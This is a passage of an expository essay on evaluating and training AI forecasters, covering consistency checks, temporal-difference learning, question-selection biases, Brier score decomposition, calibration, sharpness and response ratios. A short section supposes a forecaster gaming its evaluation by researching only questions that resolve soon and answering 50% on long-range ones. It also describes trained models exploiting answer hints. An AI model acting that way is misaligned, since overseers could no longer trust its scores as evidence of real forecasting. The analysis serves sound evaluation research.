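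The experiment should also compare time horizons, because rankings can change between horizons only a month apart. FutureSearch ran Claude Opus 4.8 with two sets of research software, and they tied on questions 30 days ahead. At 60 days, one had a Brier score of 0.154 and the other a better score of about 0.145. If consistency scores predict which version is more accurate at 60 days, and later at a year, there is some reason to trust them for longer-range forecasts. They would be a poor guide to forecasts about the next 30 years if their link with accuracy weakens over the first year.

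## What does it help to include questions that resolve?

Questions that resolve can expose a forecaster whose forecasts are consistent but uninformative, because the forecasts then have to agree with events as well as with each other. But the evaluator has to count both yes and no outcomes and separately check forecasts made on different evidence. Even then, good results on questions that resolve soon may be only weak evidence about the quality of forecasts for 2040.

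### Learning from the next forecast

Temporal-difference learning, which Arun's recursive forecasts resemble, combines a consistency check with outcomes. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, explains it with someone who forecasts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. The usual way to train this forecaster is to wait for Saturday and compare the whole week's forecasts with the weather. Temporal-difference learning compares each forecast with the next day's. If the forecaster says 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, the method immediately raises the forecast for days like Monday. Only the last forecast moves directly towards Saturday's actual weather. In symbols,

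new pₜ = pₜ + η(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ),

where η is a small step size. Cichosz, in *Truncating Temporal Differences*, defines the last prediction in each sequence as the outcome itself, as in an anchored stream.

Sutton's main example is a random walk. A counter starts in the middle of a row of five positions and moves one place left or right at each step, with equal probability. The question resolves no if the counter leaves the row on the left and yes if it leaves on the right. If the positions are numbered 1 to 5 and the exits 0 and 6, the correct probability of yes at position k is k/6, so it rises from 1/6 to 5/6 along the row.

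To pass the temporal check, a forecaster's number v(k) at each of the five positions must be the average of its numbers on either side:

v(k) = ½v(k − 1) + ½v(k + 1).

If the evaluator never learns how a walk ended and records the forecaster's own number at the exits, the forecaster passes with any straight line v(k) = a + bk that stays between 0 and 1, including the constants (b = 0). The table shows what happens when the evaluator replaces the forecaster's number at one or both exits with the outcome.

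| Forecast at position k | No outcomes | Only yes outcomes | Both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| k/6 (correct) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 1 − k/6 (backwards) | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Always 0.5 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Always 1 | Pass | Pass | Fail |

If only "yes" outcomes are counted, the forecaster must satisfy a + 6b = 1, and a constant forecast of 1 does. Kent's airfield judgement could produce only "yes" outcomes because it had no deadline. If "no" outcomes are counted too, a must be 0 and b must be 1/6, so only the correct forecaster passes.

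The result holds for other processes with a finite number of positions, provided that every stream eventually reaches an outcome and the check counts both kinds. If two forecasters pass, the gap between them at any position before an exit is the average of the gaps at the positions that can come next. Where the gap is largest, the next gaps must therefore be equally large, and so on along every path to an exit. At the exits both forecasts equal the outcome, so the gap is zero. The largest gap is therefore zero, and the two forecasters are identical.

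This argument assumes that the evaluator checks each position separately. The walk starts in the middle, so half of all walks end in yes, and an evaluator who pools all the forecasts of 0.5 will find nothing wrong with them. The constant forecaster passed the anchored movement test for the same reason. Its mistake shows up at position 5, where it forecasts 50% although its next forecast averages 75%.

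Temporal-difference learning makes this separation if the learner can adjust its forecast for each position independently. Sutton proved that such a learner's forecasts converge on average to the correct ones, whatever their initial values, if every walk ends and the steps are small enough. Without outcomes, forecasts that start at 0.5 everywhere never change, because each already equals the next. If the learner then trains on a walk that goes from position 3 to 4 to 5 and then to yes, with η = 0.5, only the forecast at position 5 changes, to 0.75. Each repeat of the walk carries the effect of the outcome back one more position, so the second pass raises the forecast at position 4 to 0.625 and the third raises the forecast at position 3 to 0.5625.

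Training on outcomes alone would also work eventually, but outcomes are noisier than good forecasts. In the two-signal example, a forecaster who has seen one yes signal should say 0.8. The outcome will be 0 or 1, with a variance of 0.16, while the next correct forecast will be 0.941 or 0.5, with a variance of 0.042. A learner that averages the next forecasts therefore needs about a quarter as many questions to estimate the 0.8 equally precisely as one that averages outcomes. Sutton saw this advantage when he trained learners on sets of ten random walks, repeating each set until the forecasts settled. Those that learned from the next forecast came closer to the true values than those that learned only from outcomes.

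The advantage disappears if the later forecasts are wrong for the cases that matter. Sutton describes a game position that usually leads to defeat but always leads to a win when players reach it from one particular earlier position. A learner that judges the earlier position by the later one will wrongly consider the earlier position bad.

Developers can train a forecaster on a mix of the outcome and its own later forecasts. *Improving Anytime Prediction with Parallel Cascaded Networks and a Temporal-Difference Loss* (Iuzzolino, Mozer and Bengio, 2021) does this with a parameter λ between 0 and 1. In the target for a forecast with n more to come, the outcome has a weight of λⁿ and later forecasts share the rest. The paper's network classifies images by giving a quick first answer and refining it, and it was least accurate at λ = 1, where every answer is trained directly on the outcome. At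 λ = 0.5, the outcome has a weight of only 0.001 in the target for a forecast with ten more to come. The rest of the target comes from later forecasts, so their errors also spread to earlier ones.

### Dropping questions that have resolved

An evaluator who asks a model the same questions every month will naturally stop asking each one once its answer is known. Dropping those questions can make the correct forecaster fail and the constant one pass.

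Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening within a year, at a steady rate. The chance that it doesn't happen that year is 0.4, so the chance that it doesn't happen in any given six months is √0.4, or 0.632. If it hasn't happened after six months, the right forecast for the rest of the year is 1 − 0.632, or about 37%. The table shows the average forecasts on many such questions.

| Forecaster | At the start | After six months, open questions | After six months, all questions |
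|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 37% | 60% |
| Constant | 60% | 60% | 75% |

On the open questions, the correct forecaster's number falls by 23 points every time, while the constant forecaster's shows no drift. But 36.8% of the questions have already resolved yes. Adding them back as forecasts of 100% gives the correct forecaster an average of

0.368 × 1 + 0.632 × 0.368 = 0.60,

and the constant forecaster an average of

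0.368 × 1 + 0.632 × 0.6 = 0.75.

The correct forecaster now passes, and the constant one drifts up by 15 points.

The random walk has the same problem. If an evaluator drops the last step of every walk, all the recorded moves from position 1 go to position 2, so the correct forecaster seems to drift from 1/6 to 2/6 and fails this kind of check, which only constant forecasts pass.

Keeping only the resolved questions is just as misleading. Every question that resolved in the first six months ended in yes, so someone who always says 100% looks perfect. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found this error in published tests of language models. One dataset contained only questions that had resolved by January 2024, including some like "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", which could have resolved that early only if the answer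 was yes. A forecaster could deduce the answers in this way for at least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset, and 10% in another. Evaluators can avoid this error by using only questions whose answers they could have confirmed by now, whatever those answers were. In the example above, this means waiting until the year is over.

### Grading only some of the forecasts

Evaluators who know the outcomes of only some questions face a problem that researchers have studied in classrooms. A teacher with too many essays to grade can ask students to grade each other's work and reward each grader for agreeing with the others, a method called peer prediction. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) points out that graders can also agree without reading anything, for example by giving long essays high marks. It proves that no general-purpose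 scheme based only on the graders' reports can guarantee that careful reading earns the highest reward.

The teacher can fix this by grading a random share of the essays and rewarding students who agree with the teacher's marks. On the other essays, the teacher could reward agreement between students or pay everyone a fixed amount. For all the schemes that Gao and colleagues examined, the fixed payment requires no more checking than the reward for agreement. This is because a student who starts reading the essays when nobody else does loses the reward for agreeing with the others, and the spot checks have to make up for that loss.

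With a fixed payment, the smallest share p that the teacher must check is

p = cost of reading / expected gain from reading when checked.

In the two-signal example, reading the first signal improves the expected Brier score by 0.09. If reading it costs the forecaster the equivalent of 0.009, the evaluator must grade 10% of the forecasts. Now suppose the evaluator rewards consistency on the ungraded questions, and an informed forecaster with small random errors earns 0.009 less there than a constant one. The spot checks must then cover both costs:

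0.09p = 0.009 + 0.009(1 − p),

so the evaluator must grade 18%. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) is more hopeful about peer prediction, and proposes measuring such schemes by how much spot-checking they could replace.

Sutton found that rewarding agreement with later forecasts speeds up learning. Gao and colleagues' result doesn't contradict this, because Sutton's learner treats the later forecast as a fixed target, whereas students who settle on a shared shortcut choose the target as well as the answer. A model that learns to make its later forecasts easy to predict affects the target in the same way.

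The classroom result also assumes that graders use the same strategy on every essay. That assumption is reasonable if students can't guess which essays the teacher will check, but a forecaster can see a question's deadline. Suppose a forecaster researches every question that resolves within a year and answers 50% to all the others. Its short-range forecasts pass the anchored check. Its forecast for a 2040 question stays at 50% until 2039 and then becomes well informed. If half of such questions resolve to yes, this stream passes the temporal check even after the outcome is known, as does the stream from the forecaster who reads only the second signal. A model can develop this strategy without any deception, because rewards that come only from short questions do little to teach it about anything else.

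One possible way round this is to ask about short-run indicators, which the Forecasting Research Institute has explored. These are questions that resolve soon and whose answers should change a long-range forecast. An evaluator can grade the forecast of the indicator, but not the forecaster's view of how its answer should change the long-range forecast. The first signal in the two-signal example is an indicator, and its outcome can't expose the coins forecaster, which correctly gives it a 50% chance of yes but learns nothing from the answer. Indicators are more useful for comparing two forecasters whose disagreement about 2040 also leads them to disagree about next year.

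### Training language models on outcomes

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models on questions with known answers. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) describes an early method in which a model answers each question more than once and learns to prefer the forecast closer to the outcome. Later projects mostly use the Brier score as the reward. They compare every forecast with the outcome, not with the model's next forecast.

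Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket and 100,000 computer-generated ones. The model was given news headlines up to a set date and produced a probability. On 1,265 later questions, combining seven of its answers gave a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1. Market prices did better, at 0.151.

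Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes a similar project from 2026, in which the forecasting company Mantic trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. Training raised the model's score on a Metaculus tournament from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's. On this scale, perfect foresight scores 100 and always answering 50% scores 0. A constant forecast of 18.8%, the share of similar questions that resolved yes in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3, almost half as much as the trained model.

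In another recent project, *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search for its own evidence and tested it on 265 questions that were undecided according to the market. They report that it beat four frontier models, scoring 0.254 against 0.256 for the best of them, Claude Opus 4.5. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, which is slightly better than all five models, though too close to the trained model's score to mean much. Better forecasts were possible, since the market's prices scored 0.189.

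A good score on one question is weak evidence that the forecaster was well informed. In one run that Afifi and colleagues published, the trained agent had to forecast on 11 June 2026 whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. It searched for Trump's positions in the 2024 election campaign, found little that was recent, and answered 20%. The question resolved no, so the agent received an excellent score of 0.04 despite its badly outdated research.

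Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained a model to search for news and forecast the same event on several dates, and scored each forecast against the outcome. On questions with two or more possible answers, training lowered the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626, while spreading the probability evenly over the answers scored 0.771. When both models were given the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one. Without any articles it scored 0.035 better, so roughly 0.025 of its advantage came from making better use of evidence. The articles that the trained model had found improved other models' scores by only 0.011 to 0.012. These results are good evidence that training on outcomes can improve both how a model uses news and its general sense of what is likely.

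Training on outcomes can also make a model overconfident. GRPO, a common training method, has the model answer the same question several times and scores each answer by its reward minus the group's average. The standard version divides this difference by the spread of the group's rewards. Suppose the right forecast is q, the model's answers are all close to p, and the reward is the negative Brier score. Without the division, the average update to the forecast is proportional to q − p, so it stops when the forecast is right. With the division, the average update is proportional to 2q − 1, which doesn't depend on p, so a model that should forecast 0.8 keeps moving towards 1.

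Turtel and colleagues found that 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale with the division, compared with 7.9% without it. Ye and colleagues prove a more general result for questions with several possible answers, where the division can also distort forecasts in other ways. In their experiments, removing the division improved the probabilities but barely changed how often the model's top choice was right.

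Another difficulty arises when the model has to supply the answer itself, such as the name of the next prime minister. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, a right answer given with confidence q scores 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one scores −q². A model that always states 0% confidence scores zero. If an answer has probability q of being right and the model states that probability as its confidence, it scores q² on average, which is only 0.0025 at q = 5%. A model therefore gains almost nothing by looking for better answers to hard questions, and the researchers found that this reward alone led to too little exploration. They fixed this by also rewarding correct answers.

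Most of these projects trained fairly small or open models, and the crowd still beats them. The best AI forecasting systems do better. Mantic's system beat the community's combined forecast and most of the professional forecasters in the Metaculus Cup in autumn 2025. At the time, it used models with no special training in forecasting. Together with the parity that the Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026, the Cup result puts the best systems about level with top human forecasters on questions that resolve within months.

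### Forecasting from a reconstructed past

Most of these projects avoid waiting for outcomes by backtesting. They give the model only information from before a past date and ask it what happened next. *FutureWorld* (2026) instead trains agents on live questions as they resolve, which prevents the answers from leaking but takes longer.

Leaks are hard to prevent because we reconstruct the past with present-day tools. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to before December 2018, they prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* uses fixed monthly news archives instead of live search, and retrieves no articles from the month before each question resolves. A language model wrote its training questions from news articles, and they often gave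 away the answers. Training on them without removing these hints made the forecasting model worse, perhaps because it learned to look for hints.

The training process can leak answers too. Turtel and colleagues showed their model each question only once, in date order, because it "learns the future" with repetition. But Paleka and colleagues warn that date order teaches a model to forecast only a short way ahead. By the time the model reaches a question that resolved in December, it has already learned what happened in November, even if the question dates from June.

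Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL* splits its questions into training and test sets at a cutoff date and removes every event that was open on that date. This limits leaks, but it may tilt the training further towards short questions. An event that stays open for a year is about twelve times as likely to be open on any given date as one that stays open for a month, so the rule removes mostly long-running questions.

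Even a large set of clearly resolved questions may provide little independent evidence. Paleka and colleagues give the example of forecasting American politics in 2025 before the 2024 election. Suppose there are 1,000 policy questions, each with a 90% chance of yes if one candidate wins and 10% if the other does, and the election is a coin toss. An honest forecaster says 50% and scores about 0.25. A gambler who bets on the first candidate and says 90% scores 0.09 if that candidate wins and 0.73 otherwise. The gambler's average of 0.41 is much worse than the honest forecaster's score, but half the time the gambler scores far better. An evaluator needs outcomes from several separate periods to tell the two apart reliably.

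The best evidence on horizons comes from Ye and colleagues, who compared training on several dates per event with training on one. Training on several dates improved the Brier score by 0.017 in the last three days before a question closed, 0.035 at three to seven days, 0.051 at seven to 14 days, and 0.072 beyond that. The earliest forecasts gained most, which is encouraging. But the training included early forecasts as well as late ones, so the result doesn't show that practice on short questions improves long-range forecasts. The evidence is also limited to horizons of months at most.

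Researchers could test whether training on short-term questions improves long-term forecasts. They could take a model whose training data end in early 2025 and train it further on questions asked that spring that resolved within a month. The model would then forecast events of late 2026 using only news from before the summer of 2025. Comparing its forecasts with those of an identical model without the extra training would show how much the short-term questions had helped. This would measure transfer from one-month forecasts to forecasts about 18 months ahead. Testing much longer horizons would require older models, but language models capable of serious forecasting are only a few years old.

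## How do sharpness and resolution expose an uninformative forecaster?

Even with the outcomes in hand, an evaluator who checks only calibration can pass a constant forecaster. If 30% of questions end in yes, a forecaster who always answers 30% is perfectly calibrated. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives the example of a place where it rains every other day. A forecaster who says 100% before each rainy day and 0% before each dry one is calibrated, and so is one who says 50% every day, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second 0.25.

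The Brier score must therefore measure something besides calibration. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a formula that splits the score into three parts, one of which, resolution, is zero for a constant forecaster.

### Murphy's decomposition

The evaluator groups the questions by forecast. In the group with forecast p, let f be the share of questions that end in yes, and let b be the base rate, the share over all the questions. The average score within the group is

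f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p² = (p − f)² + f(1 − f).

The next step is to average over the groups, weighting each by its number of questions. The average of f is b, so the average of f(1 − f) is b(1 − b) minus the average of (f − b)². This gives

Brier score = average of (p − f)² − average of (f − b)² + b(1 − b),

or reliability − resolution + uncertainty. Despite its name, the reliability term measures miscalibration, so it is zero for a calibrated forecaster. The resolution term measures how well the forecaster separates questions that tend to end in yes from questions that tend to end in no, and a larger one lowers the score. The uncertainty term depends only on the questions and equals the score of a constant forecast at the base rate. It is zero if every question ends in yes, because there is then nothing to separate.

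The table shows the formula's results after the first signal of the two-signal example. The badly connected forecaster receives the real signal half the time and a random one otherwise. The inverted forecaster takes the signal to mean the opposite of what it does.

| Forecaster | After a yes or a no | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
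| Constant | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sluggish (α = 0.5) | 0.65 or 0.35 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.1825 |
| Badly connected | 0.65 or 0.35 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.25 | 0.2275 |
| Inverted | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The sluggish forecaster has the same resolution term as the correct one because both sort the questions into the same two groups, but it assigns the wrong probabilities to them. An evaluator who notices that 80% of its 65% forecasts come true can replace 65% with 80%, and 35% with 20%, which lowers the score to 0.16. Forecasters call this recalibration. It doesn't change the constant forecaster's score, because that forecaster's single group already has the right probability.

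Judged by calibration alone, the badly connected forecaster would rank above the sluggish one. Both report the same two probabilities, but the sluggish forecaster's resolution term is four times as large, so its forecasts are more useful even before recalibration. A forecaster with α = 0.05 is harder to recognise as informed. It reports 0.515 or 0.485 and scores 0.241, barely better than the constant forecaster, but recalibration would bring its score down to 0.16 too.

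Forecasts with a high resolution term can still be misleading. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that the term ignores direction, so a classifier that is wrong every time has the highest possible resolution. That classifier also has the worst possible Brier score, because its reliability term is 1.

A forecaster that does worse than a constant may still have information worth recovering. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, considers a quantity that is the sum of two independent parts, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Always predicting 0 gives an average squared error of 2. Another forecaster sees one of the parts with random noise of variance 2 added, and reports exactly what it sees. Its error is 3, but dividing its forecasts by three lowers the error to 1.67, less than the constant's.

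### Reading the resolution term

Because the uncertainty term depends on the questions, a Brier score means little without a baseline. *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026) reports a score of 0.067 for a model of how new words spread. That would be an excellent score on 50/50 questions, but here the event happened 90.2% of the time, so a constant forecast of 90.2% scores 0.088. The model's reliability term was below 0.0001, so almost all of its advantage over the constant forecast came from a resolution term of about 0.02.

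The base-rate forecast's score minus a forecaster's score equals the forecaster's resolution term minus its reliability term. A forecaster is therefore useful only if its resolution term is larger than its reliability term, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) notes. A comparison between two forecasters must also use the same questions for both, so Li and colleagues compare two language models only on the questions that both answered. They don't fill in missing answers with 50% forecasts, because the missing answers weren't a random selection.

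The baseline can also be a market price. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, splits an agent's advantage over the market into a gain in resolution and a gain in calibration. In results from Yang and colleagues, Llama 4 Scout was slightly better calibrated than the market (average error 0.060 against 0.069), but its Brier score was much worse (0.219 against 0.187). Both forecast the same events, so the model probably scored worse because it was less able to separate events that happened from those that didn't.

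Small samples make the resolution term look too large. Suppose a forecaster picks numbers at random, and the evaluator sorts 100 of its forecasts on 50/50 questions into ten groups. By chance, some groups will contain more yes outcomes than others, and the measured resolution term will average about 0.0225, as large as the badly connected forecaster's true resolution. In the extreme case, every forecast is a different number and every group contains one question, so the forecaster seems to separate yes from no perfectly. The Brier score doesn't have this problem, because chance also raises the reliability term.

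A resolution term measured on a single date also doesn't show whether a forecaster updates. Suppose half of the questions have a 90% chance of yes and half have a 10% chance. A forecaster who knows which are which has a resolution term of 0.16 on the first day, and would keep it even without reading any news. Evaluators should measure the term on several dates. In the two-signal example, the correct forecaster's term rises from 0 to 0.09 and then to 0.132, while the constant forecaster's stays at 0.

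Pohle uses the same idea to find out how far ahead economic forecasts contain information. Average forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters showed no sign of miscalibration, but they were much less accurate for the next quarter than for the current one. In the decomposition, the whole drop in accuracy comes from lower resolution. The Bank of England's forecasts of inflation and growth had considerable resolution at short horizons, but it fell gradually towards zero at longer ones, where the forecasts were no more informative than a constant.

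### Calibration without knowledge

Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who can randomize its predictions can become as well calibrated as it likes on any sequence of events, without knowing anything about them, including their base rate.

The randomness is essential. Without it, an opponent who controls the weather and knows the forecaster's method could make every forecast wrong by at least 50 points. The opponent would keep the day dry whenever the method gives rain a probability of 50% or more, and make it rain otherwise. This strategy fails against a forecaster who chooses at random between 49% and 51%, because the opponent has to choose the weather without knowing which forecast will be picked.

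One simple method keeps a record of how often it rained after each forecast. It finds two neighbouring forecasts, the lower of which has been too low on average and the higher too high, and picks between them at random. With the right odds, the errors offset each other on average whatever the weather, and the calibration error per forecast shrinks towards zero. The method uses no weather maps, and Foster and Hart point out that an expert who followed it would have to ignore their own expertise. On the questions in the two-signal example, it would settle near 50% and score about 0.25.

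Foster and Hart therefore ask whether a forecaster can gain calibration without losing its knowledge. Ordinary recalibration needs hindsight, since the evaluator learns only at the end that 80% of the 65% forecasts came true. Their solution, "calibeating", replaces each forecast with the share of yes outcomes on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave the same number. If the sluggish forecaster says 65% and 78 of its last 100 such forecasts came true, calibeating replaces the 65% with 78%.

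In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by the full reliability term. Foster and Hart prove that it works for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an opponent. If a forecaster uses only two numbers, their bound guarantees that the procedure's score after 1,000 questions is within 0.016 of the score from the best relabelling in hindsight. The inverted forecaster's score would fall from 0.52 to about 0.16, while the constant forecaster's would stay at about 0.25.

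The procedure uses only the grouping, so the original forecasts don't have to be numbers. It could turn an analyst's "probable" and "probably not" into percentages. An analyst who calls everything a "serious possibility" puts every question in the same group, so the procedure would recover only the base rate.

### Sharpness and refinement

Sharpness is how definite a set of forecasts is. Unlike the resolution term, an evaluator can measure it without knowing the outcomes. Older papers sometimes use the word differently. In 1963 Sanders used it for the average of f(1 − f), which does require outcomes, as *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) explains. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommend maximising sharpness subject to calibration, which means first checking that the forecasts match the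 outcomes and only then preferring the more definite ones.

A simulation of 10,000 outcomes, each drawn from a bell curve with a different centre, shows why forecasts should be checked for sharpness as well as calibration. One forecaster knows the centre every time, and a "climatological" forecaster knows only the long-run distribution of outcomes. Both pass a standard calibration check, which tests whether a tenth of the outcomes fall in each tenth of the forecast distribution. But the informed forecaster is sharper, with an 80% interval 2.56 units wide, compared with 3.62 for the climatological forecaster.

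For a calibrated forecaster on yes-or-no questions, f equals p, so the resolution term is the variance of the forecasts, and an evaluator can calculate it without knowing the outcomes. It is 0.09 for the correct forecaster and 0.0225 for the badly connected one. This method gives the wrong answer for the sluggish forecaster, whose forecasts also have a variance of 0.0225 although its resolution term is 0.09.

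Gneiting and colleagues proposed their principle as a conjecture. Pohle reports that Tsyplakov proved it in 2011 for forecasts that are calibrated in the sense used here, but adds that real forecasts are rarely calibrated exactly. Pohle prefers to look for low miscalibration and high resolution together, which amounts to looking for a low Brier score. This is more practical because it also applies to forecasters like the sluggish one.

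DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, give a stricter way to rank calibrated forecasters. Forecaster A is at least as refined as forecaster B if someone who saw only A's forecasts could imitate B's by adding randomness. The imitation must be calibrated and use each number as often as B does. For example, anyone can imitate the badly connected forecaster by taking the correct forecaster's yes or no, replacing it half the time with a coin toss, and reporting 0.65 or 0.35. Nobody can imitate the correct forecaster from the badly connected forecaster's numbers, because the coin tosses have destroyed information.

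The constant forecaster is the least refined, since anyone can imitate it. The most refined forecaster predicts only 0% or 100% and is always right. *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion* (DeGroot, 1987) explains that if forecaster A is at least as refined as forecaster B, anyone who can consult only one of them should choose A, whatever decision they have to make.

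Many pairs of forecasters can't be ordered this way. Suppose an insider learns the answers to 30% of the questions in advance and says 50% on the rest, while another forecaster sees the first signal on every question. Neither can imitate the other, because the insider knows nothing about the remaining 70% and the forecaster with the signals is never certain. The forecaster with the signals has the better Brier score, 0.16 against 0.175. The insider has the better logarithmic score, 0.485 against 0.500. That score is also proper, and equals −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A client who acts only when at least 90% sure would also prefer the insider.

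Calibeating also depends on the choice of proper score. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that forecasts that calibeat another forecaster under the Brier score may fail to do so under a different proper score, although calibration itself carries over to every bounded proper score. Under any proper score, however, no calibrated forecaster can do worse than the constant forecaster at the base rate.

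### Paying for sharpness

If constant forecasts are the problem, an evaluator might try rewarding forecasts for being far from 50%. The simplest way is to subtract a bonus from the Brier score:

(p − Z)² − c(p − ½)².

This score is no longer proper. A forecaster who believes q expects (p − q)² + q(1 − q) − c(p − ½)², and for c below 1 the best report satisfies

p − ½ = (q − ½)/(1 − c),

up to the limits of 0% and 100%. With c = 0.2, forecasters do best by stretching every belief's distance from 50% by a quarter. They should report a belief of 70% as 75%, and a belief of 90% as 100%. After two yes signals, the correct forecaster believes 94% and would report certainty, although 20 of the 340 questions in that position end in no.

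The bonus encourages guessing only when forecasts aren't scored against outcomes. When they are, a forecaster who believes 50% still does best by reporting 50%. A random mover, for example, starts at 50% and tosses a coin to decide whether to jump to 80% or 20%. The average next forecast is 50%, so there is no drift. A bolder version jumps to 0% or 100%. The table compares both with the other forecasters after one step, with c = 0.2.

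| Forecaster | Drift | Sharpness bonus | Brier score once outcomes arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Correct | 0 | 0.018 | 0.16 |
| Random mover | 0 | 0.018 | 0.34 |
| Random mover to 0% or 100% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

An evaluator who rewards low drift and high sharpness would rank the worst forecaster first. No other label-free test of these forecasts could separate the correct forecaster from the random mover, since both move from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. The evaluator needs the signals or the outcomes to tell them apart. Half of the questions in each of the random mover's groups end in yes, so its resolution term is zero and its reliability term is 0.09. With an uncertainty term of 0.25, its Brier score is 0.09 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.34.

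### The bonus already in the Brier score

A sharpness bonus is also unnecessary when questions resolve, because the Brier score already contains one. For either outcome,

(p − Z)² = 0.25 − (p − ½)² + (Z − p)(1 − 2p).

The middle part, −(p − ½)², is the sharpness bonus with c = 1. The last part is a correction that averages zero for a calibrated forecaster and adjusts the bonus for a miscalibrated one. The bonus lowers the random mover's score by 0.09, but the correction raises it by 0.18, because only half of its 80% forecasts come true. The bonus lowers the sluggish forecaster's score by only 0.0225, but the correction lowers it by a further 0.045, because its groups differ more than its forecasts do. An extra bonus upsets this balance because it increases the reward for sharpness but not the penalty for mistakes.

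Other proper scores have a similar structure. DeGroot and Fienberg proved that every proper score splits into a calibration part and a refinement part, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends Murphy's three terms beyond the Brier score. An evaluator who wants to weight forecasts near 0% and 100% more heavily can therefore switch to the logarithmic score without giving forecasters a reason to exaggerate. For forecasts given as ranges, the interval score similarly penalizes both wide ranges and ranges that miss the outcome.

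Sharpness is still worth measuring separately, as long as nobody is rewarded for it. *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (2025) develops a sharpness measure for examining forecasts alongside their calibration, and notes that the usual advice for comparing forecasters is to use proper scores. Sharpness can also be used to estimate accuracy before questions resolve. If a forecaster was well calibrated on resolved questions and gives 80% or 20% on similar open ones, its expected Brier score on the open ones is 0.16. This estimate fails if the forecaster is less well calibrated on the open questions, as it may be on long-range ones.

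A sharpness term in a reward is safe only if something else keeps the forecasts calibrated, and keeping them calibrated requires outcomes. Among calibrated forecasters who answer the same questions, ranking by the variance of their forecasts gives the same expected order as ranking by the Brier score. The evaluator might as well use the Brier score, which also works when forecasts are miscalibrated.

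## How can a score penalise ignoring evidence without rewarding needless changes?

To penalise a forecaster for ignoring evidence, an evaluator has to know how far the forecast should have moved. Bayes' rule gives the answer in odds. Evidence multiplies the odds on yes by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the answer is yes, divided by the probability of seeing it if the answer is no. The response ratio compares the forecaster's actual change with the correct one:

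response ratio = (log-odds after the evidence − log-odds before it) / log(likelihood ratio).

In the two-signal example, a yes signal has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4. The correct forecaster moves from 0.5 to 0.8, which multiplies the odds by 4, so its response ratio is 1. The sluggish forecaster moves to 0.65, which multiplies the odds by 1.86, so its ratio is log 1.86 / log 4 = 0.45. The constant forecaster's ratio is 0, and a forecaster who moved to 0.9 would have a ratio of about 1.6.

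A single ratio can mislead. The sluggish forecaster's ratio is 0.53 after a second yes but only 0.23 after a no, because it is still moving up in response to the first signal. The random mover's ratio is 1 when it happens to move the right way and −1 when it moves the wrong way, so its average is 0, the same as the constant forecaster's. When the evidence is very weak, the denominator is close to zero, so a tiny change produces a huge ratio. It is safer to plot many changes in log-odds against the log likelihood ratios and fit a line, as Imran and colleagues did. The slope is then an average response ratio that gives the most weight to strong evidence.

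A forecaster can't raise this slope by adding random changes, because they are unrelated to the evidence and average out. Errors in the likelihood ratios are a bigger problem because they flatten the line. If the errors have half the variance of the true values, a perfect forecaster gets a slope of 0.67 and looks sluggish. The measure therefore depends on how accurate the evaluator's source for the likelihood ratios is. The evaluator can use constructed evidence, the forecaster's own statements before the news, a crowd or market, or the outcomes of many similar questions.

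### Constructed evidence

An evaluator who creates the evidence knows exactly how strong it is. In the card experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, which used evidence of 16 strengths, participants overreacted to weak cards and underreacted to strong ones. A test that used only cards of middling strength would have revealed neither error. In another version, participants could buy up to three signals, and they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. A forecaster with the wrong response ratio may therefore also look for the wrong evidence.

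The test should also run for several rounds, because Sobotka and colleagues found that models' updates followed Bayes' rule less closely as an interaction went on.

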